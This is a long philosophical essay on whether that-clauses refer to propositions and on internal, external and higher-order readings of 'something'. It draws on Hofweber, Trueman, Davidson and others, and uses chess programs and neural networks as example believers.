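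Güngör (2022), in *That Solution to Prior's Puzzle*, sets out a stronger reply from the philosopher Jeffrey King. King holds that "fears" is ambiguous. It expresses one relation to a proposition when followed by a that-clause and another when followed by "the proposition that …". Changing the phrase after the verb therefore changes the verb's meaning, so the two sentences can differ in truth value even if both phrases refer to the same proposition.

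The philosopher Jacob Nebel tested this proposal with sentences in which one verb has two objects. "Sally called my bluff and her grandmother" sounds odd because "called" must have two meanings at once. If "fears" were ambiguous in the same way, "Carlos fears snakes and that they might show up in his house" should sound odd too, but it sounds natural. Güngör doubts that this test is conclusive. He also finds "I believe my mother and that she helped the neighbors" acceptable, although believing a person may well be a different relation from believing that something is so.

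Moltmann also objects that King's proposal describes the change in meaning without explaining it. She points out that "something" does not produce the change, even though it is a noun phrase like "the proposition that Mary will win". "John expects something" can report that John expects that Mary will win, whereas "John expects the proposition that Mary will win" reports that he is waiting for an abstract object.

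These objections do not settle the argument in Hofweber's favor, because he also distinguishes two readings of "fears". On one reading, the verb takes a clause that says what Jane fears will happen, and on the other, it takes a phrase for an object that frightens her. He and King disagree about whether the first reading relates Jane to a proposition, and the difference between the two sentences about Jane is compatible with either answer. In *Innocent Statements*, Hofweber says that such examples raise an unsolved problem for the referential view but do not refute it. In *From Remnants to Things*, he draws the stronger conclusion that that-clauses cannot be referring expressions. The evidence from "fears" better supports the weaker claim in *Innocent Statements*.

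Nebel's solution is to deny the second premise. He holds that "the proposition that Fido barks" refers to a function that picks out a proposition in each situation, while the that-clause refers to the proposition itself. He treats "the rumor that …" the same way. Güngör objects that a rumor, unlike an abstract function, can hurt someone. In his own solution, which is based on work in linguistics, he agrees with Hofweber that that-clauses do not refer to entities.

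Another way to defend the view that that-clauses refer is to reject the first premise and say that the clause after "fears" refers to something other than a proposition. Moltmann grants that "John fears the possibility that it might be raining" is close to "John fears that it might be raining", and that "remembered" goes with "the fact that". But a that-clause would then refer to a possibility after one verb and to a fact after another, and she argues that what an ordinary referring expression refers to does not depend on the verb. The proposal also does not help with "hopes", since "John hopes the possibility that he will win" is no better than "John hopes the proposition that he will win".

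None of these examples uses "believes". "The chess program believes the proposition that the white queen is in danger" is stilted, but seems true whenever the ordinary sentence is true. Moltmann lists "believe" among the few verbs that allow the exchange, along with "prove", "infer", "accept", "assume", "establish" and "assert". "Think" does not allow it, but the grammar of "think" does not exclude every noun phrase, since we can say "John thought something".

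Hofweber's argument therefore applies to belief ascriptions only if a that-clause has the same function after "believes" as after "fears", which is plausible. In "Anna fears, and the program believes, that the white queen is in danger", a single clause completes both verbs. If it referred to a proposition for one verb and to nothing for the other, we might expect the sentence to sound strained, and it doesn't. A defender of King's view could reply that the clause refers to a proposition for both verbs, and that the verbs express different relations to it.

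### A new clause without a new object

Schiffer's step from "Fido is a dog" to "That Fido is a dog is true" gives a separate reason to think that that-clauses refer. In the second sentence the clause is the subject, a position in which we often find names. Hofweber traces this reasoning to Frege, who noticed a similar step with numbers:

Jupiter has four moons.
Therefore the number of moons of Jupiter is four.

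"Four" works like an adjective in the first sentence, but in the second it looks like a name for a number, just as "Wagner" names a man in "The composer of *Tannhäuser* is Wagner". Frege concluded that numbers are objects. The argument also needs the premise that any expression with the grammar of a singular term serves to refer to an object. *The Linguistic Approach to Ontology* calls this premise Syntactic Decisiveness.

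Hofweber thinks the premise is false and gives examples like "How Mary makes a chocolate cake is identical to how Anna makes one". The phrase "how Mary makes a chocolate cake" is the subject of this identity statement, but it would be strange to conclude that besides Mary, her cake and her baking there is a further object, a how.

Hofweber then has to explain why English has two sentences that appear to give the same information. He begins by comparing "Johan likes soccer" with "It is soccer that Johan likes". The second sentence emphasizes soccer, as opposed to other things Johan might like, without adding a new object. Linguists call this effect focus. A speaker can produce it by stressing a word, but in the second sentence the structure produces the focus.

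To show that number sentences have the same effect, Hofweber imagines a visitor who asks a local where to get lunch and hears about a pizza place and a bagel shop. When the local later asks what he had, "I had two bagels" is a natural answer, but "The number of bagels I had is two" is odd because it stresses how many bagels he had, when the local wanted to know what he ate. If the local mishears him and asks whether he had twelve, the second sentence becomes a good reply.

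Hofweber argues that ordinary identity statements do not have this effect unless the speaker stresses a word. He takes this as evidence that "The number of bagels I had is two" is not an identity statement that contains a name for a number. He thinks the speaker has instead moved "two" from its usual place next to "bagels" to stress it.

Hofweber extends the explanation to propositions. "That Fido is a dog is true" presents the information in "Fido is a dog" with a different emphasis. On this view, the two sentences are obviously equivalent because they give the same information, and the second can be true without any new object existing. The lunch example concerns number words, so it supports the claim about that-clauses only by analogy. Still, Schiffer's inference works only if the clause refers, and its position at the front of the sentence does not establish that it does.

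Hofweber also tests Schiffer's theory on a case where few philosophers want to accept the new objects. The Fountain of Youth does not exist. It seems to follow that the Fountain of Youth is a non-existent object, and so that something is a non-existent object. These steps look as trivial as the one about Fido. If Schiffer rejects them, he has to explain why they fail while his own step works. If he accepts them, a trivial step can introduce something that does not exist, so he can no longer infer that propositions exist from the fact that such a step introduces them. His theory would then be hard to distinguish from the one he gave up.

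Someone might still object that we often talk about propositions, for example when two people discuss whether what the program believes is true. Hofweber replies that "about" has two senses. In the referential sense, people talk about a thing only if they use an expression that refers to it. In the topical sense, they talk about whatever the topic of their conversation is, so they can talk about aliens even if there are none. Hofweber accepts that we talk about propositions in the topical sense. He thinks the most serious problem for his view comes from propositions that no sentence expresses.

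Those who think that-clauses refer also appeal to the fact that when two people share a belief, we can infer "There is something they both believe". Hofweber explains this inference by the internal reading of "something".

### What the clause does instead

In his book *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics* (2016), Hofweber again holds that that-clauses specify the content of a belief and do not refer to it. This says what the clause achieves but not how it combines with the rest of the sentence. Trueman, who agrees that that-clauses do not refer, fills the gap with an idea from the logician Arthur Prior. Prior divided belief ascriptions like this:

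[Simon] believes that [Sharon is funny].

On Prior's account, the "that" in "Simon believes that Sharon is funny" belongs with "believes". Most verbs that take two expressions, such as "loves", need a name or another noun phrase on each side, while "and" can have a whole sentence on each side. "Believes that" takes a name on the left and a sentence on the right. Wolfgang Künne called such an expression a prenective, from "predicate" and "connective". The speaker expresses what Simon believes by using the sentence "Sharon is funny", and nothing in the full sentence refers to what he believes.

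Künne objected that Prior had divided the sentence in the wrong place. When we rearrange it as "That Sharon is funny is what Simon believes", "that" moves to the front with "Sharon is funny" instead of staying next to "believes". This suggests that "that Sharon is funny" is a grammatical unit. The standard analysis in linguistics also treats it as one: "that" first combines with the sentence after it, and the resulting clause combines with the verb.

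Trueman accepts the objection and changes the account to meet it. He agrees that the that-clause is a unit but thinks it functions as a sentence rather than a singular term. In his view, "that Sharon is funny" means the same as "Sharon is funny", and the word "that" adds nothing to the meaning. The prenective is then "believes" alone, which takes a name on the left and a clause on the right.

Trueman suggests that even if "that" adds no meaning, it shows the hearer that the following sentence completes a verb and does not stand on its own. In "Simon believes Sharon is funny", word order makes this clear, so English speakers can leave "that" out. When the clause comes first, word order helps less and "that" becomes useful. He limits the proposal to ascriptions of belief and other attitudes, and leaves open whether it applies to other that-clauses, such as the subject of "That Fido is a dog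 is true".

Künne's evidence is also a problem for Davidson, although Trueman uses it only against Prior. Davidson puts a full stop after "that". In "That the white queen is in danger is what the program believes", the whole that-clause is the subject, and it is not obvious where the full stop could go.

### Two parsings of the chess sentence

Prior, Trueman and Hofweber use people as their examples in this debate, but the grammar stays the same when the subject is a machine. Davidson and Trueman would divide the chess sentence as follows:

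- Davidson: The chess program believes that. The white queen is in danger.
- Trueman: [The chess program] believes [that the white queen is in danger].

Trueman thinks that the bracketed clause functions as a sentence, but a philosopher who thinks that it names a proposition could use the same brackets. Hofweber does not adopt Trueman's account in these works, but Trueman thinks that the account fits well with what Hofweber says about that-clauses.

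Neither Davidson's analysis nor Trueman's relies on propositions, and on both, the speaker uses an English sentence to convey what the program believes. For Davidson, "that" refers to the speaker's utterance of this sentence. On Trueman's parsing, the speaker refers to the program and, within the clause, to the queen, but not to words or to a content.

Trueman avoids some of the objections to Davidson because he keeps everything in one sentence. The inference from "The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger" to the same sentence is valid by its form, since no demonstrative changes its reference between the premise and the conclusion. In "Every chess program believes that its queen is in danger", the word "its" is in the same sentence as "every chess program", so "every chess program" can bind it in the usual way.

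Davidson, however, better explains why we cannot replace "the white queen" with "the piece Anna carved". On his analysis, these words stand outside the sentence whose truth is in question, while on Trueman's they stand inside it. Hofweber's thesis that the whole clause does not refer doesn't explain why replacing one phrase within it with another can turn a truth into a falsehood. Anyone who adopts the thesis still needs to explain this, whether the believer is a person or a program.

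## What "they believe the same thing" quantifies over

Suppose that Anna is playing against a chess program, and that she and the program each believe that the white queen is in danger. It follows that there is something they both believe. If that-clauses refer to propositions, this inference is easy to explain, because both premises refer to the same object. Hofweber and Trueman need a different explanation, since on their view neither premise refers to an object that the two believers could share. Davidson's analysis does supply objects, but they are utterances, and people put only some beliefs into words.

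### Propositions and utterances as domains

On the usual relational analysis, "something" ranges over a domain of propositions:

∃x (B(program, x) & B(player, x))

This is true if there is at least one proposition that both believe. It does not matter whether anyone has ever expressed that proposition.

Davidson uses utterances instead. He treats "that" in "Galileo said that" as a singular term, so Davidson can infer "Galileo said something" by ordinary logic, and he welcomes this result. For belief, we can extend Lepore and Loewer's notation, in which s is a belief state and SS is the samesaying relation, to two believers:

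∃u [∃s (B(program, s) & SS(s, u)) & ∃s (B(player, s) & SS(s, u))]

In words, there is an utterance u that matches a belief state of the program and a belief state of the player. A speaker who says "The program and the player both believe that the white queen is in danger" makes such an utterance. If she uses two sentences, one about the program and one about the player, she makes two utterances of "The white queen is in danger". The inference then needs the extra premise that these utterances match.

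A more serious problem arises when nobody has put the shared belief into words. Discussing Scheffler's theory, which also relates speakers to utterances, Davidson follows Quine in noting that the utterances such a theory needs may not exist when we extend it from speech to belief. Any example we give puts the belief into words, but the program and the player could have believed the same thing before anyone gave the example. The formula above would then have been false, even though "There is something they both believe" would have been true.

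"Everything" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the program has one false belief, which nobody has ever expressed. If "everything" ranges over actual utterances, the sentence "Everything the program believes is true" is true, because no utterance matches the false belief.

One could avoid both problems by comparing the belief states directly:

∃s ∃t (B(program, s) & B(player, t) & SS(s, t))

Lepore and Loewer's answer to Schiffer suggests this approach, since they hold that "Galileo believes something" requires only that Galileo has a belief state. But the formula now mentions two states, one belonging to each believer, and a match between them, instead of one thing that both believe.

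### Why Hofweber gives "something" two readings

Schiffer's 1987 theory treated only quantifiers over propositions as substitutional, not quantifiers over ordinary objects. Hofweber objects that Schiffer needs to explain how one English word, such as "everything", can work in two ways. We would have little reason to accept a second reading if its only support were that it saves the thesis about that-clauses. Hofweber therefore looks for evidence in sentences without that-clauses.

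The main example in *A Puzzle about Ontology* (Hofweber 2005) is someone writing a psychological profile of a man called Fred. She learns that Fred greatly admires Nixon. The next day she can't recall whom Fred admires, but she remembers that many Republicans admire the same person. She can still pass on useful information by saying "There is someone Fred admires very much, and many Republicans admire that person too". The word "someone" takes the place of the name she has forgotten.

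A report of this kind would be just as useful if the forgotten name were "Sherlock Holmes". The speaker may not remember whether the person was real, so she needs a sentence that is true whichever name she has forgotten, and a quantifier over existing objects doesn't provide one.

Hofweber concludes that speakers need a quantifier whose inferential role lets them infer "F(something)" from "F(t)", whatever kind of expression t is. Logicians' simple formal languages do not need a separate quantifier for this, because every name in them stands for an object. But English has empty names, such as "Sherlock Holmes", and phrases that look like names but plausibly don't pick out an object, such as "the tiger" in "The tiger is fierce".

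Hofweber had earlier made a similar argument using the example of Santa. From "Santa is a non-existent object" it seems to follow that there is a non-existent object. Anyone who rejects this inference has to say that "Santa is a non-existent object" is consistent with "Nothing is a non-existent object", but the two seem to conflict. On Hofweber's second reading of "there is", the conclusion can be true even though no object has the strange property of not existing.

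Hofweber thinks it is normal for one word to have two such readings. "Run" contributes differently to "He ran the company well" and "He ran the race well", but the two uses are related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". Linguists call this polysemy. He holds that quantifiers are polysemous too, and that their two readings are related because they coincide in a simple enough language.

This evidence does not depend on that-clauses, but it can be disputed. Schiffer came to hold that when we discuss a story from the outside, we refer to its characters, which exist because someone wrote the story. If he is right, Holmes is an object that Fred can admire, and the ordinary quantifier is enough to analyze the report about him. Hofweber calls this account of fiction very controversial and does not accept it. A critic could also say that "the tiger" refers, because it names a species. The case for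 a second reading therefore depends on how many of these expressions do not refer.

### The two readings in symbols

On the external reading, "Something is F" makes a claim about a domain of objects:

∃x F(x)

It is true if and only if at least one object in the domain satisfies F. On the internal reading, the sentence is equivalent to a disjunction, a series of statements joined by "or" (∨):

F(t₁) ∨ F(t₂) ∨ F(t₃) ∨ …

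There is one disjunct for each expression in the speaker's language that can fill the gap. "Everything is F" is equivalent to the corresponding conjunction, in which "and" (∧) replaces "or". For quantifiers over propositions, Hofweber (2006), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, writes the disjunction as ⋁p S[that p], with one disjunct for each sentence that can replace p. For the program and the player this gives:

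⋁p (the program believes that p ∧ the player believes that p)

English has infinitely many sentences, so the disjunction is infinitely long. Hofweber claims only that the speaker's short sentence has the same truth conditions as the disjunction, not that she utters or thinks of it.

The two readings agree if every object in the domain has a term that refers to it and every term refers to an object in the domain. When an object has no term, "Something is F" can be true on the external reading and false on the internal one. When a term has no object, the sentence can be false externally and true internally, as in the report about Holmes. "Everything is F" can be false externally and true internally when an object has no term, and true externally and false internally when a term has no object. For example, if one plastic pawn has no term that refers to it and all the other pieces are wooden,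 "Everything on the board is wooden" is false externally but can be true internally, because no conjunct is about that pawn.

Two readings can also agree for different reasons. "There is a natural number larger than 100" is true in the same circumstances as "1 is larger than 100, or 2 is larger than 100, or …". A philosopher who thinks that numbers are objects will say this is because every natural number happens to have a numeral. Hofweber calls such an equivalence de facto. On the internal reading, the equivalence holds de jure, because the quantifier's function is to generalize over the instances. So we can't tell which reading a speaker is using just by checking that her sentence and the disjunction have the same truth value.

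The internal reading closely resembles substitutional quantification, and Hofweber treats the two as interchangeable for some purposes, but they are justified differently. A logician can introduce a substitutional quantifier by stipulating which expressions may fill the gap, whereas Hofweber makes an empirical claim about a word English speakers already use. He arrives at the disjunction by asking what truth conditions would give that word the inferential role speakers need. He also rejects the view that all English quantifiers are substitutional. His full formula puts ordinary quantifiers over objects in front of the disjunction, to allow for sentences containing words like "this", whose reference depends on context.

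### Three sentences and two machines

A very small language shows how the disjunction works. Suppose that it has only three sentences:

- p: The white queen is in danger.
- q: Black has castled.
- r: It is White's move.

Machine A believes that p and that q, and machine B believes that q and that r. We describe the machines by adding "believes that" to these sentences. On the internal reading, "There is something A and B both believe" is equivalent to:

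(A believes that p ∧ B believes that p)
∨ (A believes that q ∧ B believes that q)
∨ (A believes that r ∧ B believes that r)

The first disjunct is false because B does not believe that p, and the third is false because A does not believe that r. The second is true, so the disjunction is true. No part of it refers to a content that A and B share. It also does not imply that either machine stores or understands the sentence q, which belongs to the language of the person describing them.

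"Everything A believes is true" becomes a conjunction, with → for "if … then":

(A believes that p → p)
∧ (A believes that q → q)
∧ (A believes that r → r)

This version writes "p" for "it is true that p", since Hofweber takes the two to be equivalent. The third conjunct is true whether or not it is White's move, because A does not believe that r. So the conjunction is true exactly when p and q are both true. If p and q are true and r is false, everything A believes is true, but not everything B believes is.

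Someone can use the general statement "Everything A believes is true" without knowing what A believes. Hofweber gives the example of a person who thinks that a witness, Jones, told the truth at a trial but has forgotten what he said. She can't repeat his statements one by one, but she can say "Everything Jones said during the trial is true". Someone who accepts the statement about A and later learns that A believes that the white queen is in danger can conclude that the white queen is in danger.

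The external reading gives the same results if the domain contains one proposition for each of the three sentences. The two readings would give different results if the language lost the sentence q, because the disjunction would then have only two disjuncts, both false, although nothing about the machines had changed. Whether English lacks sentences for some propositions is the hardest question for Hofweber's account.

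### Quantifying into the position of a sentence

Trueman agrees with Hofweber that the external reading is not available once we deny that that-clauses refer. But Trueman argues that Hofweber has overlooked another option:

∃p (the program believes that p ∧ the player believes that p)

The variable in this formula takes the place of a sentence, whereas the x in the relational analysis takes the place of a name. Quantifiers that bind variables in sentence or predicate position are called higher-order. Skiba (2021), in *Higher-order metaphysics*, reports a growing consensus among philosophers of logic that such quantifiers are legitimate and that we can neither reduce them to quantifiers over objects nor fully explain them in those terms. Quine denied this. Trueman sees Hofweber's distinction as a new version of Quine's view, because it allows only quantifiers over objects and a substitute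 that depends on expressions.

Trueman bases his explanation of the formula on the philosopher Fraser MacBride's principle that a quantifier generalizes whatever the expressions in its position do. Names refer to objects, so a quantifier in the position of a name generalizes over objects. We use sentences to express how the world is, so a quantifier in the position of a sentence generalizes over ways for the world to be. The formula then means that there is a way for the world to be such that the program and the player both believe the world is that way.

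This wording could suggest that "ways for the world to be" are another kind of object. Trueman denies this and, following Prior, offers a clumsier version: the program believes that the world is somehow, and the player believes that the world is thus too. Here "the world is thus" stands in for a sentence, as "it" stands in for a name. Trueman compares "the world" in this phrase to the "it" in "It is raining", which does not refer to something that is raining.

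For the two machines, Trueman's formula is true because A and B both believe that q. Hofweber's disjunction is true for the same reason, but it has a disjunct about q only because the speaker's language contains the sentence q. On Trueman's reading, "There is something A and B both believe" would still be true if the language no longer contained q.

It is less clear that English can express what the formula means. *Higher-Order Metaphysics* gives a related example. A higher-order formula can generalize from the whole predicate "is wise" in "Plato is wise", but the English sentence "There is something which Plato is" generalizes only from the word "wise". If "wise" and "is wise" differ in meaning, the English sentence is not an exact translation. Some higher-order statements may then have no exact English translation, and a reader would have to learn to understand the notation without one.

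### Unspoken beliefs and the number of beliefs

The domain of actual utterances is too small to cover beliefs that nobody has put into words. The other three treatments avoid this problem if English has a suitable sentence. A proposition exists whether or not anyone expresses it, and Trueman's quantifier does not depend on sentences. Hofweber's disjunction includes every grammatical sentence of the language, most of which nobody has spoken or written. To describe the disjunction, we have to talk about these unproduced sentences, and a philosopher who wants to avoid abstract objects altogether would need to explain what they are.

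"The program believes many things" is harder for all four treatments. If beliefs are relations to propositions, we can count the propositions, but the count depends on which sentences express the same one. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, "The queen is in danger" and "The queen is in danger, and it either is or is not raining" express one proposition. On a finer-grained theory, they express two.

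Counting utterances gives the wrong result, since ten people who describe the same belief in the same words make ten utterances. If we instead grouped matching utterances and counted the groups, the groups would overlap. In Davidson's example of the man with the refrigerator, the report about a hippopotamus and the report about an orange can both match what the man said without matching each other. Davidson might reply that there is no exact number of things that a person or program believes, since he denies that questions about meaning always have sharp answers. Counting belief states would make the number depend on how the program works. A program that recalculated the threat to its queen at every move might have a new state each time, with the same content.

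The internal reading does not yet cover "many", which is neither a disjunction nor a conjunction of instances. Hofweber gives truth conditions for "something", says that "everything" works analogously, and leaves other quantifiers aside. In the small language, one can write "A believes at least two things" as follows:

(A believes that p ∧ A believes that q)
∨ (A believes that p ∧ A believes that r)
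∨ (A believes that q ∧ A believes that r)

The first disjunct is true, so the statement is too. This method works because p, q and r plainly have different contents. In English, it would also pair "The bishop is attacking the queen" with "The queen is under attack from the bishop", so a program with a single belief would count as believing two things. To exclude such pairs, Hofweber would need a condition on when believing that p is the same as believing that q. He could not explain this condition as the identity of two objects.

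The higher-order treatment needs a similar condition:

∃p ∃q (A believes that p ∧ A believes that q ∧ p ≠ q)

Here "≠" stands between sentences, so it cannot have its usual meaning, that two names refer to different objects. Skiba examines the consequences of higher-order quantifiers for identity, among other subjects. The propositional treatment has the simplest grammar for counting, but its defenders also have to say when two sentences have the same content.

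### "Something is annoying Simon"

Hofweber has replied to the higher-order proposal. As Trueman reports his reply, he accepts that higher-order quantifiers are intelligible but denies that English "something" is one of them. A higher-order language keeps the position of a name strictly separate from the position of a sentence, and English does not seem to do so. Take these three sentences:

1. Daniel is annoying Simon.
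2. That he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon.
3. Something is annoying Simon.

The third sentence seems to follow from either of the others. A person might say it because she knows that one of the others is true but not which. On the higher-order view, if the third sentence follows from the first, "something" must be a quantifier over objects, and if it follows from the second, "something" must be a quantifier into sentence position. Neither reading makes it follow from both. Hofweber's internal reading appears to avoid this problem, since his disjunction can include both sentences as disjuncts.

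Trueman replies that the problem arises for anyone who says that-clauses don't refer, whatever they then say about quantifiers. In the first sentence, "is annoying Simon" describes Daniel. In the second, if the that-clause doesn't refer, the phrase has no object to describe. So the phrase must have two readings, and so must "Something is annoying Simon", even with Hofweber's internal quantifier.

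Hofweber could answer that a disjunction is true if either disjunct is true, even when a phrase works differently in each. But one of his own examples of polysemy suggests that this answer is too permissive. "Expired" has two meanings in "John's driver's license expired on Tuesday, his parrot expired on Wednesday". Someone who knew only that either John's license had lapsed or his parrot had died could hardly say "Something of John's expired" without making a pun. "Something is annoying Simon" does not sound like a pun. This suggests that "is annoying" has the same meaning in both sentences, which neither Hofweber nor Trueman can easily explain.

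A philosopher who thinks that-clauses refer can put Daniel and the clause's referent in one domain, so that a single quantifier over objects covers both. Trueman recognizes that some readers will take the example to support this view, but he leaves the matter for another occasion. He concludes only that, once we accept that that-clauses do not refer, the example gives us no further reason to reject the higher-order reading.

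The example matters less for "There is something that the program and the player both believe". Every relevant instance of that sentence has a that-clause after "believe", so "something" does not have to generalize over both names and clauses. Even if Hofweber is right that the higher-order reading fails as a general account of English "something", it could still give the right truth conditions for this sentence.

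### Two answers to "Are there propositions?"

Hofweber developed his account of quantifiers to solve a puzzle about questions of existence. He says the question whether there are propositions seems both very hard and trivial. Philosophers have debated such questions for some two thousand years without much progress. Yet the argument about Fido appears to settle this one. If it is true that Fido is a dog, then something is true, and so there are propositions. The argument can even start from "Fido is a dog, or Fido isn't a dog", which is true whatever Fido is.

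Hofweber accepts the argument on the internal reading, where "Something is true" is equivalent to ⋁p (it is true that p) and "It is true that Fido is a dog" is one of the disjuncts. The answer to "Are there propositions?" is then trivially yes. On the external reading, the step to "Something is true" is valid only if "that Fido is a dog" refers to an object in the domain, and the argument does not show that it does. Hofweber answers no on this reading, because he thinks that-clauses do not refer and talk about propositions is not about a domain of objects.

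Hofweber compares his distinction to one made by Carnap, who also thought that philosophers ask two questions with the same words and that one is trivial. Carnap considered the other question meaningless, but Hofweber thinks it is meaningful and that metaphysicians are right to ask it.

The internal reading alone does not lead to the negative answer. Hofweber allows for a "loose" internalist, who accepts the disjunctions but takes that-clauses to refer to entities that depend on minds or language. Hofweber himself is a "strict" internalist, who denies that these clauses refer to anything. Even if strict internalism is correct, someone could insist that abstract objects with the features philosophers ascribe to propositions exist, although we never refer to them when we say what people believe. But belief ascriptions would then provide no evidence for these objects.

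On Trueman's account, "Something is the case" is also trivially true, and it introduces no objects. Trueman keeps the word "proposition" only as a convenient, approximate way of putting higher-order claims into English. Bacon (2022), in *A Case For Higher-Order Metaphysics*, argues that higher-order questions are different from questions about abstract objects, and often have different answers. When they do, he thinks metaphysicians should concentrate on the higher-order question. Hofweber (2022), in *The Case Against Higher-Order Metaphysics*, replies that this whole approach rests on a misuse of formal languages.

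Despite these disagreements, a speaker can still say that the program and the player in the chess game believe the same proposition. On Hofweber's internal reading or Trueman's higher-order one, what she says can be true even if no abstract objects exist. On the external reading, it is false if there are no propositions, however similar the two believers are.

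## Beliefs that our language cannot express

A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting a very large number of numerical connections. Suppose an observer says of one:

The network believes something that no human sentence states.

She may be wrong about this network, but her claim seems like it could be true. A network trained on data that no person has studied might classify things in ways that people have no words for. Yet on Hofweber's internal reading of "something", it appears that we could reject the observer's claim without examining the network.

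### Why the simple reading makes the sentence false

In the simplest version of the internal reading, the observer's claim is equivalent to a disjunction with one disjunct for each English sentence. One of them is:

The network believes that snow is white, and no human sentence states that snow is white.

The second half is false, because "Snow is white" is a human sentence and states that snow is white. The same holds for any other English sentence, so every disjunct is false whatever the network is like. For the same reason, "Some human sentence states each thing the network believes" comes out true of every network. Nothing researchers could discover inside a network would change either result, even though the question looks empirical.

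Hofweber discusses the problem for human languages, and applying it to networks extends what he says. In *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, he notes that nobody can give an English example of something English cannot express, since giving the example would express it. But we can give examples for older languages, such as Ancient Greek, which has no phrase for the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. We have no reason to think that English can express everything, so future languages will probably express things that English cannot. Hofweber calls the opposite view, that our language happens to be the one that can express everything, "expressive chauvinism", and he accepts that the argument refutes the simple version of his reading.

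### What a speaker can express in some context

Hofweber's solution depends on what "expressible" means. A content is language expressible if some sentence expresses it on every occasion of use. It is loosely speaker expressible if a speaker could express it in some possible context. In ancient Greek, contents about Diet Pepsi are loosely speaker expressible but not language expressible. A Greek with a glass of Diet Pepsi in front of him could have said "This wine tastes better than this", pointing first at the wine and then at the glass. No Greek was ever in that situation, so Hofweber adds an intermediate notion, factually speaker expressible, which counts only the contexts that speakers are actually in.

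It is harder to put demonstratives into the disjunction. What "this" refers to depends partly on what the speaker intends, and someone who says "There is something the network believes" has not pointed at anything. She may have no idea what the network believes. Hofweber therefore replaces the demonstratives with variables and binds them with ordinary quantifiers over objects, placed in front of the whole disjunction:

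∃y₁ ∃y₂ … ⋁p (the network believes that p ∧ …)

The sentences that replace p may now contain the variables. A sentence can contain any number of demonstratives, so the formula needs infinitely many variables, and Hofweber uses a logic that allows them.

Suppose a network steers a vehicle on Mars and believes, of a stone that no English name or description picks out, that it is loose. One disjunct is then "the network believes that y₁ is loose, and no context-free sentence states that y₁ is loose". The stone is a value of y₁ that makes this true, even if nobody ever sees it. So the observer's claim can be true if "no human sentence states" means that the content isn't language expressible, but it is still false if she means that no speaker could express the content in any context.

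The same device answers the argument that English has too few sentences to express every proposition. English has only countably many sentences, so we could in principle list them one after another. The real numbers cannot be listed this way, and for each real number there is the proposition that it is a real number, so there are more propositions than sentences. But the variables range over all real numbers, including those nobody can name or point to, and Hofweber does not require that anyone be able to refer to a variable's value.

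Binding a variable inside the that-clause from outside it has the side effect of making a belief ascription relational in Quine's sense. If the network tracks the same stone through two cameras without registering that it is one stone, the formula does not distinguish the belief it forms through one camera from the belief it forms through the other.

### From that-clauses to idealism

Hofweber's refined view still implies that English speakers can express every fact, provided that context can supply any object. This would be a remarkable coincidence if facts were independent of our language. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, sets out several arguments against this implication. One compares us with a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine beings who can represent facts that we cannot,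 just as we can represent facts that the bee cannot. Another is that human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, which gives us little reason to expect that they can represent all of reality.

He is interested in structural limits on what we can represent. He sets aside limits he considers uninteresting, such as life being too short to state the distance between every two grains of sand on earth, or some objects being too far away for us to refer to. We often represent the world by saying that an object has a property, but "p because q" joins two whole sentences and does not seem to reduce to that form. If we need more than one form of thought, there might be others that human minds lack. A fact that only such a form could represent would be structurally ineffable.

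Hofweber (2019), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, argues that there can be no such facts. As Trueman reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. That-clauses do not refer.
2. So "There is a fact that …" does not quantify over a domain of facts and must have the internal reading.
3. "There is a structurally ineffable fact" is then equivalent to a disjunction whose disjuncts have the form "Our forms of thought cannot represent that p".
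4. An English sentence replaces p in each disjunct, and no English sentence expresses anything beyond our forms of thought.
5. So every disjunct is false, and there could not be a structurally ineffable fact.

A realist would say that evolution fitted our forms of thought to the facts around us, and would have no reason to expect them to fit all facts. Hofweber argues that only an idealist has reason to expect structurally ineffable facts to be impossible in principle, and he concludes that idealism is true. His idealism is about human minds in particular, not minds in general or the mind of a god.

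This idealism is narrower than its name suggests. Hofweber does not think that electrons depend on us, and he points out that they existed before people did. In *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, a book with the same title as the article, Hofweber (2023) holds that our minds constrain but do not construct reality as the totality of facts, and that reality as the totality of things is independent of us. In a review of the book, Eklund (2025) says the case for this view rests primarily on a linguistic argument.

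In 2006 Hofweber used much the same reasoning to avoid idealism. He wrote that an idealist can explain why we are able to say everything there is to say, but so can anyone who accepts the internal reading, because on that reading the question "Can we say everything?" only generalises over what our own sentences say. The two positions may be consistent, since the idealism he rejected in 2006 made the world a product of our minds, and he still rejects that view. But a reader can accept the 2006 explanation and still doubt that a fact about the English word "something" shows that human minds have a special place in reality.

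If the argument works for facts, a parallel one works for the beliefs of machines, although Hofweber does not give it in these works. "The network believes something that our forms of thought cannot represent" becomes a disjunction, and each disjunct is false because its second half is false. The network could be far better than we are at finding out what is true, but we could not truly say that it has thoughts of a kind we cannot have.

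### The future physicists

Trueman thinks the internal reading gives the wrong answer to a more modest question, whether present-day English can express every fact. Speakers a thousand years ago could not have stated quantum mechanics, because their languages had no way to express concepts such as *lepton* and *superposition*. It seems inevitable that in another thousand years there will be theories that we cannot state in today's English.

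Trueman asks us to imagine a conversation between physicists of the 31st century. We can translate their remarks about the weather, but when they turn to physics, we can translate less and less of what they say. They refuse to assert certain sentences until they have the right evidence, and they draw inferences that combine sentences we can translate with sentences we can't. This strongly suggests that the untranslatable sentences mean something. Trueman argues that, on Hofweber's view, anything the physicists say meaningfully must have a translation, so Hofweber would have to say that the untranslatable sentences are meaningless, however much they look like science.

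Trueman knows that Hofweber's full account in effect supplies a name for every object. He replies that we cannot express the physicists' facts because we lack the concepts, not the names. A speaker can say "This is loose" about any stone, but needs the concept of being loose to do so.

Hofweber had considered a similar case in 2006, the property of being a quark, which no English phrase could express in 1600. He sketches two ways English could have acquired the word "quark". Physicists may have introduced it through observable effects, as "the kind of thing that causes these effects on the measuring instrument". An earlier speaker could then have expressed the property too, if someone had put the instrument in front of him. Or the theory of quarks may define the word implicitly, so that a quark is something the theory truly describes. An earlier speaker could then have expressed the property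 by stating the theory.

Neither proposal clearly handles the 31st-century case. The phrase "the kind of thing that causes these effects" appears to pick out a kind. If kinds are objects over which the outer quantifiers range, Hofweber has accepted objects very like properties, though he refuses to treat properties as objects. If "the kind" instead has an internal reading, it generalises over predicates that English already has, and the missing predicate isn't among them. Switching to "something that resembles whatever caused this reading" may not help, because two things can resemble each other in many respects, and English may have no word for the respect that matters.

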